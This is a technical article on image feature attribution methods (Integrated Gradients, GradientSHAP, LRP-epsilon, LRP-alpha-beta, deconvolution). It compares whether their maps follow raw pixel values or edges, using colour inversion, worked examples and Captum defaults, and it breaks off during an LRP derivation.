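# Raw Pixel Values or Edges: How Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LRP-epsilon, LRP-alpha-beta and Deconvolution Differ

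## What attribution maps show, and how raw values differ from edges

Feature attribution methods score how much each feature of an input, such as each pixel of an image, contributed to one output of a neural network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) reversed the number code for colours, so that dark pixels had the large values. The scores from GradientSHAP, LRP-epsilon and (mostly) Integrated Gradients followed the pixel values, while LRP-alpha-beta and deconvolution still marked edges and other structure that stands out.

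### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* is the set of scores for one prediction, one per input feature. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider a network that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into an output $F(x)$. They define the attribution as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to a reference input, the *baseline*. For object recognition, they take a black image as the natural baseline. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they define "contribution".

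Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) write in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that a map depends on the network, the input, and the class whose output it explains. So one photograph can have one map for "dog" and another for "cat", and a second network trained on the same data may well produce different maps for both.

Scores can also have signs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats a positive score as evidence that the class is present and a negative score as evidence against it. A colour pixel has three numbers and so three scores, which researchers have to merge to draw a single picture. Clark and colleagues average the absolute values of the three scores. A pixel that counted heavily against "dog" then looks just like one that counted heavily for it,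 so their comparisons cover only the size of the scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues have in mind users such as a doctor who wants to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, or a developer debugging a model. Both need a map that depends on the network. A faint copy or outline of the input image would look plausible next to the original but wouldn't help either of them.

### Pixels, layers and the backward pass

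An image reaches a network as a grid of numbers. The cat and dog pictures in the experiments of Clark and colleagues measure 128 by 128 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 49,152 numbers per image. Clark and colleagues scale these numbers so that 0 encodes the darkest value and 1 the brightest. The numbers that encode a pixel are its *raw values*. The convention is arbitrary, since a program that displays 0 as the darkest value could be replaced by one that displays 0 as the brightest, and the picture would look the same if each value $x$ were changed to $1 - x$.

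The classifier is a convolutional network. Its basic operation, *convolution*, slides a small grid of weights (a *filter*) across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products, and adds a constant called the *bias*, which doesn't depend on the image. The sum then goes through a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Max pooling* shrinks the resulting grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The cat and dog networks use 3 by 3 filters and 2 by 2 blocks. They apply this sequence three times, with 64, 128, and then 256 filters, and end with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer. The last layer has one output per class.

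Training adjusts a network's weights and biases in small steps to reduce classification error, and edge detectors tend to emerge without anyone designing them. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined a network trained on 1.3 million photographs and found that its second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, while responses to dog faces appeared only in the fourth layer.

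This makes a map that resembles an outline drawing hard to interpret. The network may rely on outlines, or the method may mark outlines whatever the network does. Sundararajan and colleagues described this problem more generally, reporting that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

The *gradient* of the output with respect to the pixels lists how fast the output changes as each pixel's value changes slightly. Software computes it in a *backward pass*, which starts at the output and works down to the pixels one layer at a time. At a convolution, the pass multiplies the incoming derivatives by the filter weights. At a ReLU, it lets a derivative through if the unit was above zero and stops it otherwise. At a max pooling step, it sends the derivative to whichever position held the largest value. In a network built from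 these parts, a pixel's value never appears as a factor in the gradient. It affects the gradient only by helping determine which units are above zero and which positions hold the largest values in pooling. Some attribution methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value.

### Two kinds of sensitivity

A method is *value-sensitive* if its scores rise and fall with the encoded number of a pixel, other things equal. It is *edge-sensitive* if its scores are high where neighbouring pixels differ, whichever of them has the larger number. Take a photograph of a bright, even sky above a dark roof. Under the usual encoding, a purely value-sensitive method gives high scores all over the sky. A purely edge-sensitive one gives the sky next to nothing and marks the roofline, on the sky side and the roof side alike. Real methods can show some of both tendencies, or neither. (Sundararajan and colleagues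 also use the word "sensitivity", for an unrelated requirement: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.)

In most demonstrations, sensitivity to raw pixel values and sensitivity to edges would produce the same map. Clark and colleagues, for example, overlay a light, translucent logo with lettering on their photographs. The logo raises the raw values of the pixels it covers and adds sharp outlines, so it has high *salience* (the degree to which an image structure stands out by intensity or by local contrast) on both counts. A map that marks the logo therefore doesn't show which kind of sensitivity the method has.

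To tell sensitivity to raw values from sensitivity to edges, an experimenter has to change the pixel values without changing the edges. *Colour inversion* does this by replacing each value $x$ with $x' = 1 - x$ and reversing the encoding, so that 1 now means darkest and 0 brightest and the picture looks the same. The logo is still light and sharp, but its pixels now have small values. Value-sensitive scores on the logo should fall relative to the rest of the image, while edge-sensitive scores should stay high.

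### The Laplace filter under colour inversion

Clark and colleagues compare the five methods with two references that involve no trained model at all. One is the raw image, treated as if it were its own attribution map. The other is the *Laplace filter*, a convolution with fixed weights:

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. Suppose the left half of a small patch has the value 0.9 and the right half 0.3. A bright pixel at the border between them has three neighbours at 0.9 and one at 0.3, so the output there is $3.0 - 3.6 = -0.6$. The dark pixel across the border has three neighbours at 0.3 and one at 0.9, which gives $1.8 - 1.2 = 0.6$. Further from the border, a pixel and its neighbours all have the same value, so the output is 0. The table shows four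 pixels in one row of the patch, from left to right.

| | Bright, away from border | Bright, at border | Dark, at border | Dark, away from border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Laplace output | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Raw value after inversion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Laplace output after inversion | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Absolute Laplace output, both encodings | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

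This works for any image. The kernel's nine weights sum to zero, so the constant 1 in $1 - x$ drops out. The minus sign flips the sign of the output, and the absolute value removes that flip. Inversion does change the raw values, so the half that was bright now has the smaller numbers.

The Laplace filter measures something slightly narrower than edge-sensitivity as defined above. On a smooth ramp, where values rise by the same amount from one pixel to the next, neighbouring pixels differ but the output is zero, because the brighter neighbour on one side offsets the darker one on the other. The filter responds more strongly to thin lines than to borders. A one-pixel-wide line of 0.9 on a background of 0.3 gives 1.2 in absolute value, twice the figure for the border in the table. An edge-sensitive method might therefore agree with the Laplace filter on the lettering of a logo but disagree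 on soft shading.

What inversion does to a network takes one more line of algebra. For a first-layer unit with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$,

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + b = \sum_i (-w_i)\, x'_i + \Big(b + \sum_i w_i\Big).$$

So every network in the old encoding has a counterpart in the new one, with negated first-layer weights and shifted biases, that gives the same outputs for the same pictures. The image margin can be an exception if the network pads it with zeros. Clark and colleagues train new networks on the inverted images instead of converting the old ones, and training may not arrive at the exact counterpart. But the pixels contain the same information in either encoding, so inversion is a fairly clean test of how a method treats the pixel values.

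### Two pixels and five methods

The smallest case in which the question comes up has two neighbouring pixels, $x = (0.9, 0.3)$, and a single edge unit:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 0.6.$$

The unit, which has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0, is also the output of this tiny network. If both pixels brighten by 0.05, the output stays at 0.6. Under colour inversion the pixel values become 0.1 and 0.7, and the counterpart unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x'_2 - x'_1)$, also outputs 0.6.

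As long as the first pixel is brighter, the output depends only on the difference between the two pixels, which does not determine how much credit each deserves. A value-sensitive method would favour the first pixel in the original encoding and the second after inversion, while an edge-sensitive method would mark both pixels in both encodings.

Clark and colleagues test five methods, which in order of age are these:

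- Deconvolution (2013), from Zeiler and Fergus, runs the network's filters in reverse, from the output down to the pixels, and lets only positive signals through at each ReLU layer.
- LRP-epsilon (2015) is one rule of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, in which Bach and colleagues share out the output score layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. This rule divides the score in proportion to each unit's signed contribution, with a small constant to keep the division stable.
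- LRP-alpha-beta (2015) comes from the same paper and shares out the score with separate weights for positive and negative contributions.
- Integrated Gradients (2017), from Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the result by the difference between the two.
- GradientSHAP (2017), which Clark and colleagues credit to Lundberg and Lee, takes gradients at random points between baseline and input and averages their products with that same difference, according to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a software library that implements it.

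### Explaining an output and finding informative features

Some people use attribution scores to learn why a network gave a certain output, and others use them to learn which features carry information about the label, the true class of the image. Gevaert and colleagues call the first kind of attribution model-centric and the second data-centric. They point out that the answers can differ, since a network may use only some of the informative features, or may overfit and use features that carry no information in general. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives an example of each purpose: applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction about them, and researchers who search RNA sequencing data for the features that truly matter.

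The answers can also differ in a less obvious way. Suppose the first pixel's 0.9 consists of 0.6 from an animal's fur and 0.3 from a haze over the whole picture, and the second pixel's 0.3 is haze alone. If haze is equally common in pictures of cats and dogs, the second pixel carries no information about the class. The network still needs it, because the unit recovers the 0.6 by subtracting the second pixel from the first. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. The second pixel should get a non-zero score if the goal is to explain the output, but zero if the goal is to find informative features.

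Clark and colleagues hold attribution methods to the second standard. They follow earlier work by Wilming and colleagues, which counted a feature as important only if it was statistically associated with the label. They chose this standard because users apply attribution maps to find shortcuts, such as a watermark that happens to appear with one class, and a method that also marks uninformative watermarks cannot show which ones are shortcuts. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) has a simpler example of an uninformative feature, a white border added to randomly selected images. Like the logo, a white border on most photographs is bright and sharp-edged, so a method of either kind could mark it.

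Neither standard is causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) limits causal effects to how a prediction would change under an outside intervention on a feature, and treats the output of gradient-based methods as associations relative to a chosen reference.

A value-sensitive map can be a sound explanation of a model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly debug a linear model's prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. That product is value-sensitive by construction, and it fairly describes what the model added up. An edge-sensitive map can be just as accurate about a network that relies on edges. Either kind of map is a problem for explaining an output when its scores would look much the same for a network that had learned something else.

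## Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP: gradients multiplied by the distance from a baseline

The products $w_i x_i$ of coefficients and feature values explain a linear model, but a deep network has no single coefficient per pixel, and the gradient is the nearest substitute. The obvious first attempt at an attribution is therefore *gradient times input*, $x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$. Sundararajan and colleagues start from this product and show where it breaks down, using a network with one input and one ReLU:

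$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives the only feature a score of 0, even though that feature raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients fixes this by adding up the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input.

### The path integral

With $\bar{x}$ for the baseline, the Integrated Gradients score of pixel $i$ is

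$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t\,(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt.$$

The points $\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})$ lie on a straight line from the baseline ($t = 0$) to the input ($t = 1$). If the baseline is black, they are darkened copies of the photograph. At $t = 0.5$, for example, every pixel has half its value. The integral averages the gradient for pixel $i$ over all these points, and the factor in front is the pixel's distance from the baseline. In the one-ReLU example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the change in the output.

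In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar{x} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - \bar{x})\Big).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. For the one-ReLU example, 20 steps give 0.9 and 300 give about 0.993, if the slope at the kink counts as 0.

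### Completeness and the two founding axioms

Users can check whether they have taken enough steps, because the exact scores add up to a known total:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}).$$

This property is *completeness*, and it follows from the chain rule. As $t$ grows, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\, \partial F/\partial x_i$, with the gradient taken at the current point on the line. Integrating each term from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives one score, so the scores add up to the total change in the output. This holds for ReLU networks too, because the function only needs to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output for the baseline is close to 0, because the scores then add up to roughly the output for the image itself.

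One of the two axioms behind Integrated Gradients is Sensitivity(a), the requirement of a non-zero score mentioned in the previous section. Completeness guarantees it, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, all the others have a distance of 0 and therefore a score of 0, so that feature has to account for the whole change in the output. Despite its name, Sensitivity(a) differs from value-sensitivity. Gradient times input is value-sensitive in a linear model but violates Sensitivity(a) in the one-ReLU network.

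The other axiom, *Implementation Invariance*, requires identical maps for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The inner expressions differ when $x_1 < 1$, but the outer ReLU then outputs 0 in both networks. At the input $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. LRP gives the two networks different scores, which Integrated Gradients can't do because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

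Many other methods satisfy both axioms, such as those that integrate gradients along a curved path from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues single out the straight line by also requiring symmetry, which means that two features must get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the same formula in other ways. I'd be careful about how much to conclude from that.

 

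*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each of these characterisations fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. None of them specifies the baseline, which matters most for how the scores respond to pixel values.

### The distance from the baseline

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put several methods into a common form that separates two factors. For Integrated Gradients, with $G_i(x)$ for the averaged gradient, it is

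$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot G_i(x).$$

The first factor, the distance from the baseline, does not depend on the network. With a zero baseline, it equals the pixel's raw value, so multiplying by it (the *input multiplication*) makes the scores depend directly on how an image encodes brightness.

Ancona and colleagues defend the multiplication with an example about money. Suppose an investor's capital in ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The coefficients show that another dollar would earn most in the second investment. The products, 105,000 and 10,000, show that most of the final capital came from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients a *local* explanation and the products a *global* one, and argue that people who want an explanation usually want the global kind. This is persuasive for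 money because zero dollars means no investment, but whether a black pixel means the absence of anything depends on the picture.

Under a zero baseline, a pixel encoded as 0 always gets a score of exactly 0, however the network uses it. For example, the edge unit from the previous section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, outputs 0.6 for the input $(0.6, 0)$, but would output 0 if the second pixel were as bright as the first. The unit depends on the darkness of the second pixel as much as on the brightness of the first, but the scores are $(0.6, 0)$. This doesn't violate Sensitivity(a), which covers only features that differ from the baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, noting that an all-zero baseline implies that black pixels will not stand out as important.

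When the baseline is black, nearly black pixels also tend to get low scores, because a score can't exceed the pixel's distance from the baseline times the steepest gradient along the path. For a pixel at 0.05 to match the score of one at 0.9, its average gradient has to be 18 times as large.

For the two-pixel input $x = (0.9, 0.3)$, the edge unit is active along the whole path from black, since scaling both pixels down leaves the first one brighter. The gradient is $(1, -1)$ throughout, so

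$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (0.9 \times 1,\; 0.3 \times (-1)) = (0.9, -0.3).$$

The scores add up to the output, 0.6. If both pixels brighten by 0.05, the output stays at 0.6 but the scores become $(0.95, -0.35)$. After colour inversion, the counterpart unit gives the scores $(-0.1, 0.7)$. In absolute terms, inversion reduces the first pixel's score from three times the second's to a seventh of it, although the picture and the output are the same.

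The reversal comes from the baseline. An all-zero image is black under the usual encoding and white under the inverted one. If the baseline stays black, its pixels have the value 1 after inversion, the distances are $(-0.9, -0.3)$, the gradient is $(-1, 1)$, and the scores are $(0.9, -0.3)$ again. This holds for any network and its exact counterpart, because inversion flips the sign of both the distance and the gradient. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists the general property as *affine scale invariance*, which means that shifting and stretching the input and the baseline leaves the scores unchanged if the model changes to match. So the encoding affects Integrated Gradients only when the baseline keeps the same number and therefore represents a different brightness.

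### From Shapley values to GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP looks quite different on paper. The name comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who propose *SHAP values*, an application of the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value treats the features as players who join a game one at a time, and it pays each player the average change that their arrival makes. For $M$ features,

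$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

In the two-pixel example, with 0 standing in for a missing pixel, the pixels can be added in two orders. If the first pixel is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.9, and the second pixel then lowers it to 0.6. If the second pixel is added first, the output stays at 0 because the ReLU blocks negative sums, and the first pixel then raises it to 0.6. Averaging each pixel's contribution over the two orders gives $(0.75, -0.15)$. An image with 49,152 numbers has far too many orders to average this way, so practical methods approximate the result.

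Lundberg and Lee describe six approximations, and GradientSHAP isn't one of them. Captum credits its version to later code by SHAP's primary author. The underlying idea appears in the work of Erion and colleagues, Lundberg among them, as *expected gradients*:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x},\,t}\left[(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t\,(x - \bar{x})\big)\right].$$

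Here $\bar{x}$ is a random image from the training data and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures with synthetic data, though the margins were small (for example, 3.731 against 3.667).

Random baselines make the scores depend less on raw pixel values. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the SHAP value $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. A black pixel where images are usually bright then gets a non-zero score, and inverting the colours doesn't change the scores, because it also inverts the average pixel value. The two-pixel example behaves similarly with one black and one white baseline image. The black baseline gives $(0.9, -0.3)$, the white one gives $(-0.1, 0.7)$, and their average, $(0.4, 0.2)$, is the same in both encodings.

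### GradientSHAP with one black baseline

Captum's source code shows what the library does for each sample. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, picks a baseline at random from those the user supplied, and picks a random point on the line between them. It computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between the noisy image and the baseline. The final map is the average over $n$ samples:

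$$\mathrm{GS}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(x_i + \varepsilon^{(k)}_i - \bar{x}^{(k)}_i\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar{x}^{(k)} + t_k\,\big(x + \varepsilon^{(k)} - \bar{x}^{(k)}\big)\Big).$$

If the noise $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the only baseline is the zero image, this shrinks to

$$\mathrm{GS}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(t_k\,x).$$

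Since each $t_k$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of the sum is the integral in Integrated Gradients, so GradientSHAP estimates the same score by random sampling. For the two-pixel example, it gives $(0.9, -0.3)$ on every run because the gradient is constant along the path. This differs from the Shapley value, $(0.75, -0.15)$. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page, the scores approximate SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between baseline and input. The edge unit is not linear once single pixels drop to 0.

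The defaults in Captum make this special case easy to reach:

| Setting | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 for every pixel, unless the user supplies one | Supplied by the user |
| Gradients per image | 50 | 5 |
| Points on the path | Fixed | Random |
| Standard deviation of noise | No noise step | 0 |
| Multiplication by (input − baseline) | On | On |

The entries for Integrated Gradients come from Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, and those for GradientSHAP come from the source code. For Integrated Gradients, Captum places and weights the 50 points by Gauss-Legendre quadrature. An older Captum page lists the same GradientSHAP defaults of five samples and no noise, so they probably also applied in version 0.7.0, which Clark and colleagues used. They kept the defaults and gave GradientSHAP a single zero image as the baseline, although Captum recommends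 more than one baseline. Their versions of the two methods therefore estimate the same quantity, Integrated Gradients with 50 fixed points and GradientSHAP with 5 random ones.

Five samples can give a rough estimate. In the one-ReLU example at $x = 2$, each sample contributes either 2 or 0, depending on which side of the kink it lands. The score is correct when averaged over many runs, but one run in 32 gives 0 and one in 32 gives 2. On an image, the errors at different pixels are not independent, because Captum draws one $t$ per sample and applies it to every pixel. Each sample is therefore a complete gradient map for one darkened copy of the photograph, multiplied by the photograph.

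The two methods should therefore give nearly identical results, and Clark and colleagues found that they mostly do. With standard colours, the presence of the logo accounts for 64% of the variation in its relative score under Integrated Gradients and 63% under GradientSHAP. Across eight such comparisons, four for the presence of the logo and four for the training data, the two methods never differ by more than two percentage points. They do differ visibly in one inverted-colour setting, where the networks had never seen the logo in training. There, the logo's relative score falls under GradientSHAP but not under Integrated Gradients. Judging by the formulas, only sampling error could explain this. That error need not cancel out in the comparison, because Clark and colleagues take absolute values after averaging, and the absolute value of a noisy estimate is on average at least as large as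 that of the true score.

This agreement also means that when the attributions from both methods follow the raw pixel values in the same experiment, the second result adds little evidence to the first.

### Edges multiplied by brightness

If the averaged gradient $G_i$ were the same for every pixel, a map with a zero baseline would be a copy of the image. In a convolutional network, $G_i$ usually varies between pixels. The weights of an edge filter roughly sum to zero, so the gradient can be close to zero inside an even region and large at its borders.

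For example, suppose a network adds up the absolute differences between neighbours in a row of pixels, which it can do with two ReLU units per pair. The row contains a one-pixel-wide line of 0.9 on a background of 0.3, so the output is 1.2 in either encoding. The table gives the gradient and the Integrated Gradients score, using a zero baseline throughout and a slope of 0 wherever two neighbours are equal.

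| | Background, away from line | Background, next to line | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Score | 0 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Raw value after inversion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient after inversion | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Score after inversion | 0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The map looks like a drawing of edges multiplied by brightness. The uniform background scores zero in both encodings, even when its raw value is 0.7, so the map is not a copy of the image. But inversion cuts the line's absolute score from 1.8 to 0.2 and more than doubles the scores beside it. Clark and colleagues measure the score on the logo's pixels relative to the image average. For a thin, light logo, inversion could sharply lower that measure even if the network responded only to edges and the map still traced the logo's outline from the outside.

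The table also illustrates that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline equals gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. Darkening the whole image by a constant factor leaves the same units active, so the gradient doesn't change along the path from black. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-epsilon also equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. If the network has biases, some units switch on or off as the image darkens, and the gradient averaged along the path can differ a good deal from the gradient at the photograph.

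Published maps show this mixture. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The interiors of the lesions got negative scores and their edges positive ones. Raw pixel values are never negative, so with a black baseline the sign of a score always comes from the averaged gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues also remark that a black baseline may give cleaner pictures of "edge" features than a baseline of random noise. For their object-recognition examples, they display the scores by scaling the photograph's pixels with them. This multiplies by the image a second time, so some of the crispness of those pictures comes from the photograph. Ancona and colleagues similarly note that the input multiplication itself often sharpens a map, but that it remains unclear how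 much of the sharpness comes from the original image.

Clark and colleagues found that, for both Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, the pattern that accounts for most of the variation across the maps of watermarked images resembles the corresponding pattern for the Laplace filter. This result came from images with standard colours, where the logo is both bright and sharp, so it is consistent with the product of edges and brightness but doesn't rule out other explanations.

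There is also evidence that the network's gradients visibly affect the maps. Erion and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same small images, with and without a penalty for giving neighbouring pixels different scores. The penalised networks produced visibly smoother maps for the same test images, so the difference had to come from the gradients. This is an unusually favourable case for finding such an effect, because the penalty acts on the scores directly. The penalty also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 0.93 to 0.85.

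### Limits of the derivation for trained networks

Some of these results hold for every network, trained or not. A pixel at the baseline value scores exactly 0, the scores add up to the change in the output, and GradientSHAP estimates Integrated Gradients when it uses a single zero baseline and no noise. An experiment that contradicted any of these would indicate a software bug.

Value-sensitivity has no such guarantee. In the one-ReLU network, inputs of 1.5 and 2 both score 1, because the averaged gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the baseline. A network that responded most strongly to mid-grey could give a brighter pixel a lower score. The formula forces the score to 0 at the baseline and limits it nearby. Further away, the score depends on how the averaged gradient varies with the pixel value, which only measurements on trained networks can show.

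The axioms don't help much here. One of them, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of 0 for any feature on which the output doesn't depend at all. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, which in principle prevents its maps from marking a logo the network ignores. But a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a logo will nearly always change its output a little, even if no training image had one. The axiom sets no limit on the score of a pixel with a slight influence and a large raw value.

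Inversion also changes the total that the scores have to add up to. With the baseline left at 0, the total in the original encoding is the output for the photograph minus the output for a black image. In the inverted encoding, the output for a white image is subtracted instead, and a trained network may well respond differently to black and white images. The averaged gradient changes too, because the path now runs through copies of the photograph that fade to white instead of black, and different units may be active along it. The two-pixel example has neither complication, so its swap from $(0.9, -0.3)$ to $(-0.1, 0.7)$ predicts the direction of the effect in a real network better than its size.

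## LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta: two rules for sharing out a score

Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP use only the gradients of the network as a whole. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network's internal connections, and its two rules differ in how they divide the score at each unit. LRP-epsilon equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so its scores depend directly on the raw pixel values, while LRP-alpha-beta scores depend much more on contrast.

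### Relevance conservation

A unit's part of the score is its *relevance*. Let $R_j$ be the relevance of unit $j$, and let $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ be the portion that unit $j$ passes to unit $i$ in the layer below. Bach and colleagues define LRP by two requirements:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

Each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it has, and its own relevance is the sum of the portions it receives from above. The total therefore stays the same in every layer, and the pixel scores add up to the output:

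$$F(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p.$$

This property is called *relevance conservation*. It resembles the completeness of Integrated Gradients, but the relevance scores sum to the output itself rather than to its difference from the output for a baseline image, so LRP needs no baseline.

Very different maps can satisfy conservation. As a warning, Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides the score of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Take the edge unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from the earlier sections, with the input $(0.9, 0.3)$ and the output 0.6. The terms are 0.9 and −0.3, so this rule gives the scores $(0.45, 0.15)$. They add up to 0.6, but the second pixel gets a positive score although it lowered the output. The rule gives every input a score with the same sign as the prediction, which Bach and colleagues consider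 unrealistic for many classification problems. So whether a map follows raw values or edges depends on the formula for $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, not on conservation.

### The two formulas

Let $a_i$ be the value of unit $i$ (or of pixel $i$, in the lowest layer), $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $b_j$ the bias of unit $j$. Unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the sum that enters the ReLU is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. LRP-epsilon divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions:

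$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is small and positive, and $\mathrm{sign}(z_j)$ is −1 for negative $z_j$ and 1 otherwise. Together they keep the denominator away from zero, where the ratio could become arbitrarily large. For the edge unit, $R_j$ and $z_j$ are both 0.6, so if $\varepsilon$ is negligible they cancel and the pixel scores equal the contributions, $(0.9, -0.3)$.

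LRP-alpha-beta sorts the contributions by sign before it divides anything:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}, \qquad R_{i \leftarrow j} = \alpha\, p_{ij} R_j - \beta\, q_{ij} R_j, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \beta.$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ is the contribution if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The denominators $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the sums of the positive and the negative contributions, and each includes the bias if it has the matching sign. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the inputs that raised the sum share $2$ times the unit's relevance, and those that lowered it share $-1$ times that relevance. The edge unit has one input of each kind, so the scores are $(1.2, -0.6)$.

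The literature has two conventions for $\beta$. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the fractions and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Clark and colleagues (2026) follow this notation and write the same setting as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$.

If a unit has only positive contributions and no bias, the second fraction is 0/0. Software that treats it as 0 passes down $\alpha R_j$, which is twice the unit's relevance when $\alpha = 2$, so relevance is not conserved. For most uses, though, the pattern of the scores matters more than their absolute size.

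### Why LRP-epsilon equals gradient times input

Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence by induction and credit Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues with earlier proofs, both from 2016. Assume that $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore and that the bias stays in the denominator. The claim is that every unit in every layer has the relevance

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

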